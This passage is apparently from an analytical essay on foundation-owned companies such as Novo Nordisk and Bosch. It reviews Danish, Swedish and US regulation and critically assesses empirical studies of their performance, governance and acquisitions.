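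The bill tightened controls on insiders at the same time. A foundation must disclose its dealings with board members, their close relatives and companies connected to them. Contracts with board members must be on market terms, the board must approve them at a meeting, and the auditor must report any non-trivial breach. Danish lawmakers seem to worry more about self-dealing than about accumulation.

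Tax rules encourage foundations to give. A Danish foundation can deduct its charitable grants from its taxable income. It can also deduct money it sets aside to consolidate its capital, since foundations usually cannot raise new capital from outside, as the legal scholar Feldthusen explains. The state has sharply cut this subsidy for accumulation. The second deduction was originally capped at 25 percent of the foundation's grants and is now capped at 4 percent, so a foundation that gives away 100 can now deduct up to 104, down from 125.

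The Danish business ministry's 2024 reply to a member of parliament, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 269 alm. del*, put the yearly cost of foundations' special tax rules at about DKK 3.6 billion. The figure comes from an expert group's 2024 report, which set out four ways to limit the deduction for grants. According to a later answer to parliament, the group found arguments for and against limiting it. Cutting the deduction would raise revenue but weaken the main financial incentive to give.

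### Swedish foundations and the tax on dividends

Sweden sets a stricter condition for tax relief. A Swedish foundation with an approved charitable purpose pays no tax on dividends and capital gains if, over a period of years, it spends about four fifths of its current income on that purpose. Current income means dividends and interest, but not gains on shares.

While Sweden taxed private wealth heavily, a family could avoid most of the tax by moving its shares to a foundation, and could keep its influence over the company through seats on the foundation's board. *The rise and decline of industrial foundations as controlling owners of Swedish listed firms* (Henrekson, Johansson and Stenkula, 2020) links both the rise and the later decline of these foundations to such incentives. Sweden abolished its inheritance and gift taxes in the mid-2000s and its wealth tax soon afterwards, which removed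 much of the reason to create new foundations. Some Swedish founders may therefore have cared more about control and a lower tax bill than about giving money away, and a low grant rate at their foundations may be what they intended.

The four-fifths rule does not prevent a foundation from accumulating wealth. If its shares return 6 percent a year, 2 percent in dividends and 4 percent in price gains, it has to give away only 1.6 percent of its assets each year. Its wealth then grows by 4.4 percent a year and doubles in about 16 years, nearly as fast as under the 1 percent grant rate. The effect of an income-based rule also depends on how much income reaches the foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants in 2025 were well above the DKK 6 billion dividend it took from Novo Holdings, so such a rule would hardly constrain it.

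### The American law of 1969

The United States Congress looked at foundations that controlled companies and concluded that many of them neglected charity. The Treasury had made much of this case in a 1965 report, objecting that donors got an immediate tax deduction while charities could wait many years for any benefit. The congressional committees behind the Tax Reform Act of 1969 added that people who use a foundation to control a business may become so absorbed in its success that they neglect the foundation's charitable work. The committees also thought such companies might compete unfairly, because an owner that paid no tax could accept a low return.

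The act has two main remedies, a minimum payout and a limit on business holdings. The minimum payout has been 5 percent of a foundation's investment assets since the early 1980s. Under the limit on holdings, a private foundation, together with its donors, managers and their families, may hold at most 20 percent of a company's voting shares, or 35 percent if outsiders have effective control. A foundation that exceeds the limit first pays a tax on the value of the excess, originally 5 percent and now 10, and then 200 percent if it still does not sell. A foundation normally has five years to dispose of shares it receives as a gift. Foundations that already had large holdings in 1969 got longer, in some cases decades. The trust that controls Hershey falls outside these rules because it supports a school.

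The act is weaker evidence of drift than it may look. Congress relied largely on examples of abuse and did not compare the grants of foundations that controlled companies with those of similar foundations that did not. Many of the examples involved living donors and their families, who had a personal interest in keeping control, unlike boards that choose their own successors and have no family stake. The argument about attention still applies to such boards, because running a large company can be more interesting than giving money away, even for people who gain nothing from it.

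Joel Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University, disputed the reasoning in a 2001 essay that compared American and German rules. He pointed out that foundations need dividends to meet their expenses. That answers the charge that they would neglect income, but it covers only the transfer of money from the company to the foundation. Money can still accumulate above the company, as most of Novo Holdings' profit did in 2024 and 2025.

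Having different people oversee the company and the grants is a simpler remedy for distraction than selling the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation manages its commercial activities and its grants separately, and Bosch goes further by putting the votes and the charity in different bodies. The charge of unfair competition is the weakest of the three. A foundation-owned company pays the same corporate tax as its competitors, and a foundation that accepts a low return has less to give its grant recipients but is not obviously unfair to anyone else.

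The payout rule might have been enough to deal with neglect. The Novo Nordisk Foundation would have to pay out 5 percent of DKK 694 billion, or about DKK 35 billion a year, more than three times what it awarded in 2025. Dividends of DKK 15 billion and about DKK 14 billion from a 6 percent return on its other investments would cover most of that, and the foundation could meet the rest for many years without selling a controlling share. Lauritzen Fonden would have to pay out DKK 476 million a year, which would use up its DKK 473 million in securities and cash within about a year unless its companies paid it far larger dividends. A payout rule on its own therefore forces some foundations to sell and leaves others in control, depending mainly on how much they own besides the company.

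Congress softened the limit in 2018. Newman's Own, the food company founded by the actor Paul Newman, had belonged entirely to a foundation since his death in 2008, and the foundation was running out of time to sell. A private foundation may now keep a company if it owns all the voting shares and did not buy them. The company must hand over all its net operating profit each year, except for a reasonable reserve for working capital. Large donors and their relatives may not manage the company or sit on its board, and most of the foundation's board must be independent of the company. Neither Novo Nordisk nor Bosch would qualify, since both have other shareholders and keep much of their profit.

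## Share-price reactions and natural experiments

Studies of dated events can give better evidence of what foundation control does to a company than comparisons of accounts, but their results so far are mixed. Share prices in Germany, Austria and Switzerland rose when foundations announced that they would reduce their stakes, which suggests that investors prefer less foundation control. In Denmark, companies that moved to foundation ownership performed no differently afterwards from similar companies that did not. Foundation-owned companies seem to have come through the 2008 financial crisis somewhat better than others. Acquisitions offer the most direct test of whether managers without owners expand their companies for the sake of size, but the same two researchers have reported opposite results on this question.

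### How the methods work

If Novo Nordisk earns more than another drug maker, the foundation may be the reason, or the company may have been better all along. Comparing results before and after a dated event helps separate the two explanations, because a lasting advantage, such as a strong brand, is present both times. Some studies use a change in ownership, such as a foundation's sale of shares. Others use an outside event that affects companies with every type of owner, such as a financial crisis. Economists call this second kind of event a natural experiment. But founders chose which companies to give away, so those companies may respond differently for reasons unrelated to the foundation.

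To measure how a share price responds to news, researchers first estimate from earlier months how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

where *α* is the share's usual daily return when the market stands still and *β* is how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of an announcement and the share rises 3 percent, the abnormal return is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 percent. Researchers add up these returns over several days, because news can leak early or take time to sink in, and then average the totals over many announcements. The result is the market's estimate of what the news is worth to shareholders. It leaves out any value to staff or to the people who receive a foundation's grants, and nobody can calculate it for an unlisted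 company such as Bosch.

Difference-in-differences is a method that compares how two groups change before and after an event that affects them differently. This invented example uses Tobin's q:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-owned companies | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Other companies | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 |

The method leaves out the 0.2 by which the foundation-owned companies started out higher and counts only the 0.4 by which they fell less. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the event had affected them equally.

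### When foundations buy or sell shares

*Foundation ownership and shareholder value* (Achleitner, Bazhutov and colleagues, 2020) studied 81 announcements from 1993 to 2016 in which foundations said they would raise or lower their stakes in 29 listed companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It also covered 75 similar announcements by other large shareholders in foundation-owned companies. The table gives the average abnormal return from the day of the announcement to three days later.

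| Announcement | By a foundation | By another large shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stake | +2.2% | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Larger stake | +0.7% (not significant) | +1.1% |

Investors therefore seem to treat foundations differently from other large shareholders. The share-price reactions when a foundation reduces its stake and when another large shareholder does so differ by 3.0 percentage points, a statistically significant gap. An earlier version of *Foundation ownership and shareholder value* showed the same pattern for Germany alone, based on 52 announcements according to Thomsen. The result was similar when the researchers left out family foundations, so it does not seem to be a reaction to founding families.

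Share prices did not fall when a foundation bought more shares, though they should also have fallen then if foundation control were simply bad for shareholders. Achleitner and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

The size of the foundation's stake also matters. In Germany, a shareholder with more than 25 percent can block some important decisions, such as changes to the company's articles. Over the seven days around the announcement that a foundation was reducing its stake, share prices rose by 5.1 percent on average if the foundation had started with less than 25 percent, and fell by 0.2 percent if it had started with more. Over the shorter period in the table, they rose by 3.4 and 1.5 percent respectively, and the second rise was only weakly significant. Many foundations with less than 25 percent probably do not control the company, so the strongest reactions, which come from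 only 12 announcements, are the least relevant to control without owners.

Schröder and Thomsen found a similar pattern in companies' accounts when they followed the same companies over time. In their estimates, return on assets falls as a charitable foundation's share of the equity rises, and at a stake of about 22 percent the return is 4 percentage points lower than with no foundation stake. It then recovers, returning to its starting level when the foundation holds about 45 percent. One possible reason is that a foundation with a fifth of the shares can obstruct a takeover but has too few votes to replace bad managers itself.

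A change in a foundation's stake often comes with other news. In 2013, for example, the Krupp foundation announced that it would not take part in a capital increase at the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp, and so lost its blocking minority. The share price that day would have reflected investors' views of both the capital increase and the foundation.

Shareholders may also welcome a smaller foundation stake because it makes a takeover more likely, and buyers usually pay a premium. Hershey's shareholders might have received one if the company's sale had not been blocked. A foundation that refuses such a bid because its charter demands independence costs the other shareholders money, even though it is not serving itself. Achleitner and colleagues suggest that investors may dislike foundations' weak monitoring, their other goals or the restrictions in their charters, but acknowledge that they cannot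 tell these explanations apart. Their results are therefore good evidence that some investors see foundations as a drawback, but they do little to show that the foundations have drifted.

Investors may also be undervaluing foundation-owned companies. Achleitner and colleagues point out that these companies' accounts look about as good as other companies'. But Schröder and Thomsen find that foundation-owned companies have a higher Tobin's q, which is hard to reconcile with undervaluation, although their sample covers many more countries.

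### When companies move to foundation ownership

Following a company as it moves to foundation ownership is a more direct test than watching a foundation adjust its stake. Kuhn and Thomsen's 2015 study of such moves in Denmark found no significant change in performance, which is evidence against the idea that a company soon declines once it has no owner. But Thomsen's 2018 review lists the study as a working paper in progress, and doesn't give the margin of error or the number of companies that changed ownership. If only a few dozen did, the study could easily have missed a fall of 2 percentage points in return on assets. If it uses the same Danish records as the project's other papers, it also covers at most about 12 years after a gift, and those in control could take much longer to drift into serving themselves.

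Thomsen explains why such studies are rare. To isolate the effect of foundation ownership, researchers need companies whose ownership changed for reasons unrelated to performance, but most foundations keep their companies for decades. The timing of a gift is also rarely random. A founder who gives away a company is often about to retire, so a new chief executive may arrive at about the same time as the new owner.

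Block and Fathollahi write that a transfer to a foundation is associated with slower sales growth afterwards. However, their main evidence compares foundation-owned firms with matched firms, which does not show whether growth slowed after the transfer or was already slow before it.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Hard times are a useful test of a board's commitment, because a committed board should spend its reserves to keep its promises, while a self-serving one would protect them. Schröder and Thomsen used the financial crisis, which no company's ownership had caused, for a difference-in-differences study. They matched foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry, and compared how the two groups changed from the years before to 2009 and 2010.

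Tobin's q rose by 0.38 more in the foundation-owned companies than in the others, a large difference given a sample average of about 1.4. In a stricter version that allows for differences in companies' starting levels and countries' rates of recovery, the estimate falls to 0.17 and is only weakly significant. This version also uses the unmatched sample, so it is unclear which change lowered the estimate. Still, some of the larger figure may reflect differences between countries' stock markets.

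The test may also measure recovery more than resilience. Judging by the number of observations, "before" seems to mean 2007 and 2008, and share prices had already collapsed by the end of 2008. A company whose shares fell sharply in 2008 and rebounded in 2009 could therefore look better in this test than one whose shares had hardly fallen and so had little to regain.

The evidence on jobs is much weaker. Schröder and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies kept more of their employees, with a difference of 0.67 in the natural logarithm of headcount. Taken literally, headcount almost doubled relative to the other companies (*e*^0.67 ≈ 1.95). Avoiding layoffs cannot have so large an effect in two years. The estimate comes from only 197 observations and does not give each company its own starting level, so it may partly reflect which companies reported their headcount in which years. The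 margin of error runs from 8 percent fewer employees to more than four times as many. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge that the estimates are not highly significant, but conclude that foundation ownership protects jobs in a downturn. That may be true, but these figures are too imprecise to support it.

*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), a separate paper by the same researchers, examines ratings of companies' environmental and social policies. It found that foundation-owned companies kept up their efforts during the crisis and committed to larger emission cuts than other companies after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. If they spent on such causes only because they had money to spare, one would expect them to cut back in a crisis. But these ratings depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, and committing to emission cuts is easier than making them.

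### Parental leave in Denmark

In 2002, Denmark extended job-protected parental leave from 26 weeks to 52. All employees had the same right to it, but they may hesitate to use it if they fear for their careers. Conyon and colleagues (2026) used Danish administrative records to compare foundation-owned companies with similar family-owned ones. After the reform, leave per employee rose by 1.3 to 2.0 weeks more in the foundation-owned companies than in the family-owned ones. The result held under two ways of matching the companies, for new and long-serving employees, and for full-time and part-time staff.

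This is one of the cleaner designs in the field because parliament set the date of the reform and applied it to everyone. It is less clear what the result shows about the companies. Employees may have taken more leave because they trusted a foundation-owned employer not to punish them for it, as the theory of believable promises predicts. Their managers may also have accepted the absences because they were under less pressure to keep costs down. Either way, ordinary employees benefited rather than the people in control.

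The comparison with family firms also limits the result. Some family owners know their staff personally and may discourage long absences, so comparing foundation-owned companies with companies that have many small shareholders might show no difference. The difference from family firms is also modest, at 5 to 8 percent of the 26 weeks that the reform added.

### Acquisitions

Share-price reactions directly test Jensen's prediction that unchecked managers will overpay for other companies. Suppose a company worth 10 billion pays 1.2 billion for a business worth 1 billion to it. Its shareholders lose 200 million, so its share price should fall by 2 percent if investors see the mistake at once. If foundation-owned companies are prone to empire-building, their shares should do worse than other companies' when they announce acquisitions.

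Schröder and Thomsen's earlier slides cover 469 acquisition announcements from 2012 to 2020 by 182 companies, only some of them foundation-owned. Abnormal returns were 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points lower for foundation-owned companies, depending on the number of days counted, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. Returns for companies owned by charitable foundations were 2.0 to 6.1 points lower, apparently compared with companies owned by family foundations, since the number of deals drops to 68. The slides list "lower acquisition performance" at charitable-foundation-owned companies among the main conclusions.

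In their July 2025 paper, Schröder and Thomsen report the opposite. Foundation-owned companies had abnormal returns 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than other companies, and those owned by charitable foundations did 2.0 to 3.3 points better than those owned by family foundations. They suggest that foundation-owned companies buy only when the benefit is clear, because paying with new shares would dilute the foundation's control and paying in cash would use up reserves. This is plausible, but foundations had the same reasons for caution when the earlier analysis came out the other way, and they do not explain why the result changed.

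| | Earlier slides | July 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in the main comparison | 221 | 196 |
| Source of deals | Zephyr database | Orbis M&A database |
| Deals included | Announced purchases of controlling stakes | Completed purchases of a majority, worth at least $10 million |
| Market index | Index of the company's own country | Russell 3000, an index of American shares |
| Expected return | Estimated from the share's past movements | Same as the index that day |
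| Foundation-owned against other companies | 0.8 to 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 4.5 to 4.9 points higher |
| Charitable against family foundations | 2.0 to 6.1 points lower (68 deals) | 2.0 to 3.3 points higher (54 deals) |

The choice of index is the most questionable difference. If the Copenhagen market rises 2 percent on a day when American shares do not move, an ordinary Danish share will also rise by about 2 percent. Its abnormal return is roughly zero against the Danish index but about 2 percent against the Russell 3000, even if investors are indifferent to the acquisition. Stock exchanges also have different trading hours, and because Tokyo closes before New York opens, a Japanese share cannot react to American news until the next day.

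Schröder and Thomsen defend the American index by arguing that a national one could include part of the effect they want to measure. This is a fair point for Denmark, where Novo Nordisk alone can move the whole index. In most countries, though, one company's acquisition hardly affects the market, and the national index is the better choice.

The rules for including deals could also affect the results. The later analysis includes only completed purchases, so it leaves out any that a company abandoned, perhaps because its share price had fallen. This would make foundation-owned companies' deals look better if those companies were more likely than others to drop unpopular ones, and worse if they were less likely. The minimum of $10 million is easier to justify, because a very small purchase gives investors little information.

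Neither set of estimates is very solid. The number of observations in the slides is the number of deals multiplied by the number of days counted, so 68 deals become 748 observations over 11 days, although each deal has only one total return. The slides describe no correction for this repetition. If Schröder and Thomsen made none, the true margins of error for the 11-day figures could be up to 3.3 times as wide as they appear, and none of the results for charitable foundations would be significant at the usual level.

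The later paper does allow for repeated deals by the same company, but its main estimate is suspiciously large. Before any adjustment, the average abnormal return over seven days was 1.2 percent for foundation-owned companies and 0.9 percent for the others. Over 11 days, it was 1.4 and 0.7 percent. Adjusting for the country, the target's industry and the type of deal raises the gaps from 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points to 4.5 and 4.8. For the company worth 10 billion, an advantage of 4.8 points would be 480 million, almost half the value of the business it bought.

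The adjusted model also accounts for more than 70 percent of the variation in abnormal returns, and for more than 80 percent in the comparison between types of foundation. Share-price reactions to acquisitions are normally hard to predict, so such a close fit suggests the model has too many variables for so few deals. With only 54 deals, a few unusual ones can also decide the result. If 27 of them were in the charitable-foundation group, a single deal with a return 30 percentage points lower would reduce that group's average by 1.1 percentage points.

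For foundation-owned companies as a whole, the two analyses conflict less than their headline results suggest. The margin of error for the 11-day estimate runs from 4.9 points below other companies to 1.8 above in the slides, and from 0.1 to 9.5 points above in the later paper. Both ranges include a small advantage, such as the unadjusted gap of 0.7 points. Investors probably react to foundation-owned companies' acquisitions much as they do to other companies'. This is some evidence against widespread empire-building, because regular and serious overpayment should have produced clearly worse reactions.

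The two results for charitable foundations cannot both be right, and neither is strong enough to settle the matter. Schröder and Thomsen could help resolve this by taking one list of deals and changing the index, the filters and the control variables one at a time. This test is particularly important because the result became more favourable to the kind of foundation that helps fund the research, although nothing suggests that funding influenced the choice of method.

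Even a clear answer would apply only to listed companies, while the risk of unchecked spending is probably greater in unlisted ones.

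## Why some foundation-owned companies do better than others

Among about 110 Danish foundation-owned companies, those that kept some distance from their foundation earned much more than those with the same people on both boards. This suggests that a board without owners performs better when most of its members come from outside the company and when outsiders own part of the capital. Founding-family members on the board also seem to help. There is little sign that a stock exchange listing or a charitable purpose makes a board more demanding. These are all correlations, and successful companies may find it easier to attract outside shareholders and to separate their board from the foundation's.

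### Measuring distance

Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) used accounts from 2003 to 2008 to compare 113 Danish companies with one another, all with a foundation holding more than half the votes. The size threshold was at least 50 employees, DKK 30 million in assets or DKK 40 million in sales, so many of the companies were fairly small. A revised version with 110 companies, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021. Copenhagen Business School and a Yale Law School fund paid for the original work.

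Some of these foundations are barely separate from their companies. The same people sit on both boards, and the foundation has no office or staff. Others have their own board, an office elsewhere and stakes in several companies. Hansmann and Thomsen call this separation managerial distance and measure it with six yes-or-no questions, giving a company one point for each yes.

- Do no more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board?
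- Does anyone other than the foundation own part of the company's capital?
- Do the company's shares trade on a stock exchange?
- Does the foundation own more than one company?
- Do the foundation and the company have different addresses?
- Does the charter give the foundation a general charitable purpose, as opposed to a narrow one or none?

The average score was about 2. The table applies the index to two invented companies.

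| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Same six people on both: 0 | One shared member: 1 |
| Capital | Foundation owns everything: 0 | Foundation owns 60%: 1 |
| Shares | Unlisted: 0 | Listed: 1 |
| Foundation's companies | One: 0 | Two: 1 |
| Address | Same: 0 | Different: 1 |
| Charitable purpose | Any good cause: 1 | Medical research only: 0 |
| **Score** | **1** | **5** |

Hansmann and Thomsen then estimated how profitability varies with the score:

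return on assets = base + 0.99 × score + adjustments for size, equity ratio, industry and year

Company B should therefore earn 4 × 0.99 ≈ 4.0 percentage points more on its assets than an otherwise similar Company A. If each has assets of DKK 1 billion, that is DKK 40 million a year, with a margin of error from 13 to 66 million. The difference is large compared with the average return in the sample, which was about 5 percent.

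The 2018 version counts outside ownership only if the outside shares are unlisted, so no company can score more than 5. Company B then scores 4. Each point is worth 1.1 percentage points, so the gap is 3.3 percentage points.

### Virtual owners

A director who sits on the boards of both the foundation and the company has to judge plans he or she helped to make. A foundation director with no part in running the company sees roughly what an outside owner would see, such as its results and perhaps its share price. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that such directors become "virtual owners", who judge the company as a profit-seeking owner would.

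Hansmann and Thomsen suggest several reasons why a foundation's directors might oversee a company better when they are separate from its management. Managers have fewer chances to lobby directors they seldom meet. Directors who took no part in a decision are less likely to defend it out of overconfidence or groupthink. Directors may also identify with the foundation and come to see the company as a means to its ends. The data do not show which of these explanations is right. The first two would only help a board that already wanted the company to do well, while identification could explain why directors with no share of the profit would want that. In the 2018 version, Hansmann and Thomsen add that foundation directors often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes, almost as if they were the founder's heirs.

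Pay is unlikely to be what motivates foundation directors. Directors of the largest Danish foundations received an average of about $13,600 in 2010, roughly a third of what directors of listed companies received, and about a tenth of foundation directors received nothing. Some earned more in total, because many also sat on the company's board and would normally receive a second fee. But directors of the 14 listed foundation-owned companies earned roughly $76,000, about the same as directors of the 14 largest other listed companies, even though the foundation-owned companies were almost twice as large. These figures count against the idea that directors use their control to overpay themselves.

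Too much distance between a foundation's board and its company could also do harm, since the board has to know the company to judge it. Hansmann and Thomsen remark that a foundation board that lived and met in Tahiti would be unlikely to govern a Danish company well.

### How well the index holds up

In the 2018 version, the average return on assets was about 3 percent for companies with scores of 0 or 1, 4.1 percent for a score of 2, and 12.6 percent for a score of 5. Only 13 percent of the observations had a score of 4 or 5. The 69 percent of observations with scores of 2 or less had an average return of about 3.6 percent, which means many companies had weak results even though the overall average was respectable.

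The figures for board overlap are less tidy than the theory suggests.

| Share of the foundation's board drawn from the company's directors and executives | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25–50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50–75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75–99% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Only companies that share one or two directors with their foundation show an advantage from separation. Those directors can keep the foundation informed without dominating its board, which fits Hansmann and Thomsen's view that some contact is useful. But this group contains fewer than 20 companies, and a handful of very profitable ones could produce the result. Performance does not improve steadily with separation. Companies with identical boards do about as well as those whose boards half overlap, and companies with no overlap do worst.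 The index still gives companies with no overlap the same point for separation as those with one or two shared directors.

It is also unclear which parts of the index matter. In the 2013 paper, board separation is clearly the most important, worth a little over 2 percentage points of return on assets. When the 2018 version estimates all six parts at once, board separation is worth 1.3 points and not statistically significant. Only unlisted outside ownership is significant, and only weakly. Hansmann and Thomsen conclude that the combination matters more than any single part, which may be true but gives a board little guidance on how to improve its governance.

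A foundation with its own chief executive should be more independent of its company. Hansmann and Thomsen originally included having a separate chief executive as a seventh part of the index, but dropped it because it did not help to predict profitability. In the 2018 analysis, companies whose foundation had its own chief executive earned 2.8 points less than others with the same score. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a full-time executive may come to identify with the company and influence the foundation's board. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result. Keeping the seventh part would probably have weakened the index's link with profitability.

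### Whether success comes first

A company that does well may grow, list its shares to raise capital, and recruit outside directors to reassure investors. Its foundation can then afford an office and a second company. In that case, a high score would be a result of success. Hansmann and Thomsen offer several replies to this objection.

They argue that most foundations arrived at their structure more or less by accident, through family circumstances or the founder's circle of friends. Foundation directors said they had given the matter little thought. The structures also hardly changed during the study, while profits rose and fell.

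Hansmann and Thomsen then calculated 1998 index scores for about 80 of the companies. These predicted profitability in 2003–2008 about as well as scores from those years did, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This rules out the possibility that good results in 2003–2008 raised the scores in those years, but earlier success could still explain both the scores and the profits. For example, a company that flourished in the 1970s and listed its shares in the 1980s would have had a high score in 1998 and might still have been very profitable in 2005.

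Profits in 1998 are little help here, because they did not predict the same companies' later profits either. One year's profit is evidently a poor measure of lasting success, and Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that a five-year average might have given a different answer.

A better test would follow companies as they separate their boards. In the 2018 version, the link between score and profitability disappears when each company is compared only with itself over time. But scores changed so little that the margin of error for each point on the index runs from 1.9 points lower profitability to 2.0 points higher, so this is little evidence against the theory. After a government committee reported in 2012, Denmark adopted a rule that a foundation should avoid a majority of shared directors or explain why it has one. Researchers could now check whether companies that separated their boards because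 of the rule became more profitable.

From 1988, Danish law let savings banks become listed companies controlled by foundations, but required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Only 6 of the 17 banks that converted survived until 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Parliament abolished the requirement in 2011, after seeing Hansmann and Thomsen's early results. Overlapping boards may well have contributed to the failures, but Hansmann and Thomsen also point out that these banks had no admired founder for directors to identify with. They do not compare the failure rate with that of other Danish banks.

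### Outside shareholders and stock exchange listing

In the 2018 figures, companies wholly owned by their foundation had an average return on assets of 3.7 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for those with unlisted outside shareholders and 10.6 percent for listed companies. After adjustment for size, industry and the other parts of the index, listing made no detectable difference, but having unlisted outside shareholders was associated with a return about 2 percentage points higher.

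Outside shareholders cannot outvote the foundation, but they can complain, and directors may feel responsible for their money. Some of these shareholders are employees or members of the founder's family, who have influence of their own. But outsiders also prefer to buy into good companies, so the companies with outside shareholders may have been better to begin with.

The benefit of distance between the boards may depend on having outside shareholders. Among the 67 companies wholly owned by their foundation, Hansmann and Thomsen found practically no link between the index and profitability. The estimate is imprecise, and these companies cannot score points on the index for outside ownership or a stock market listing. Still, a separate foundation board should matter most in these companies because they have the least outside control, and there is no evidence that it helped them.

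Schröder and Thomsen write that return on assets seems to peak when a foundation holds around half the equity, which would fit the Danish figures. However, the estimates they cite form a U-shaped curve, which keeps rising after its low point instead of peaking.

Findings differ on whether a stock exchange listing matters. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish data, the listed companies' lead disappeared after adjustment, and Block and colleagues found no significant difference in Germany. In Schröder and Thomsen's 2025 paper, unlisted companies had a return on assets 3.4 percentage points higher than listed ones, and the gap grew to 4.9 points after adjusting for size and age.

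The results may differ partly because the researchers studied different unlisted companies. Schröder and Thomsen matched listed and unlisted companies by size, so their unlisted companies are mostly large, and in Denmark only the large foundation-owned companies outperform others of their size. Large unlisted companies may therefore do very well even if the typical unlisted one does not. Either way, these studies don't consistently support agency theory's prediction that a share price and outside investors make foundation-owned companies more profitable.

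### Charitable foundations and founding families

German companies owned by family foundations earned more on their assets than those owned by charitable foundations, as agency theory predicts. Block and colleagues argue that people who run charitable foundations often lack the business knowledge or motivation to monitor managers.

Schröder and Thomsen, by contrast, found in their international comparison that companies under charitable foundations had significantly higher profits per unit of sales, but they do not claim an advantage in return on assets. High margins can go with an ordinary return on assets, as they did in Thomsen's early Danish sample. The results differ too much to show that either kind of foundation is the better owner.

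A charitable purpose could in principle motivate directors and employees. Hansmann and Thomsen cite an experiment by Dijk and Holmén in which people shirked less when their employer gave its income to charity. In the Danish data, companies whose foundations had a general charitable purpose earned slightly more, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. The measure is poor because it counts a foundation devoted entirely to medical research the same as one with no charitable purpose.

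Family members on the board seem to make more difference than the foundation's purpose. In the 2018 version, companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more on their assets if someone with the founder's surname sat on the foundation's board. The 2013 estimate was 1.7 points and not statistically significant. Thomsen found a similar advantage in Denmark in 1999, and Block and colleagues found that German foundation-owned companies did better with family members in management or on the supervisory board.

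Founders' relatives on the board usually cannot sell the company or outvote the other members, but they may care about the family name and notice problems early. If so, the success of foundation ownership may depend partly on the family's continued interest, which may fade over the generations. About half of the Danish foundations no longer had any family members on their boards. Families may also be more willing to stay involved in a company that is doing well.

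### Who appoints the board

None of these studies tests whether boards that outsiders appoint do better than boards that choose their own successors. This is a serious gap, because self-perpetuation is one of the main reasons to expect drift.

Danish foundation directors were 64 years old on average and had served for nearly ten years, compared with 55 and about seven for directors of listed companies. Hansmann and Thomsen infer that foundation directors are not trying to impress future employers, and that long service may help them maintain shared standards. But long service among people who choose one another could equally make a board reluctant to admit mistakes.

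Foundations can choose their boards in different ways. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, and some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants or for people chosen by an outside organisation. Carlsberg has survived for a long time, but it is only one case. Norway's ownerless savings banks, which held elections, also did well, but they differ from industrial foundations in many other ways.

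Hansmann and Thomsen could measure the influence of only one outside group on these boards, the employees. Danish law lets a company's employees elect a third of the foundation's board, but they did so at only 21 percent of the foundations. Employees' share of seats had no significant link with profitability, whether on the foundation's board or the company's. With so few employee directors, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

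A foundation's directors are powerful because they can replace the company's board, even if they seldom do so, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Charters normally state who chooses these directors, so researchers could add the appointment method to the index and test whether it affects company performance.

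## Novo Nordisk and Bosch under pressure

Novo Nordisk and Bosch both struggled in 2024 and 2025, and the bodies that control them responded very differently. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed for a new chief executive, then replaced most of the company's board and made its own chair the company's chair. Bosch kept its management, continued to spend heavily on research and acquisitions, and announced thousands of job cuts. There is little sign that insiders enriched themselves at either company. The concern is that power at Novo Nordisk has become concentrated in a few people, and that Bosch retains nearly all its profit but has lately earned very little on it.

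### A century of insulin

Novo Nordisk grew out of two rival Danish insulin makers. Thomsen (2016) recounts in *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk* that the first, Nordisk, started in 1923 as a nonprofit foundation that meant to sell insulin at cost. Unpaid scientists sat on its board, and any profit went back into the company or to diabetes research and care. Two brothers, Harald and Thorvald Pedersen, started the second, Novo, in 1925 and set up a foundation for it in 1951. The rivals brought out longer-acting insulins in 1936, 1946 and 1953, an insulin identical to the human hormone in 1982, and an injection pen in 1985, before merging in 1989.

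From 2005 to 2015, the merged company spent around 15 percent of its sales on research. Over the same period, its return on assets rose from 19 to 54 percent, and the share of earnings it paid out rose from 33 to 47 percent. Its share price rose more than twentyfold between 2002 and 2015, well ahead of its main competitors, Eli Lilly in the United States and Sanofi in France.

*Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*, a paper in business history, credits the foundations with keeping the company independent and shielding it from short-term pressure. They clearly did keep it independent, because nobody could buy the company without the foundation's consent. Whether the research needed a foundation is less clear. Thomsen points out that insulin is difficult and costly to make and that large producers have an advantage, which protects them from much of the competition that other drug makers face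 when patents expire. Eli Lilly has also sold insulin since the 1920s, mostly under ordinary investors, although a charitable endowment holds a minority stake. A company could therefore stay committed to diabetes for a century under either kind of owner.

Thomsen interviewed several past and present leaders of the company and the foundation for his study. The foundation later gave his business school DKK 10 million for a professorship in foundation governance, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Novo Nordisk Endowed Chair in Enterprise Foundation Governance*. His figures come from the annual reports, but his praise for the company's values deserves some caution.

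### Losing the lead in obesity drugs

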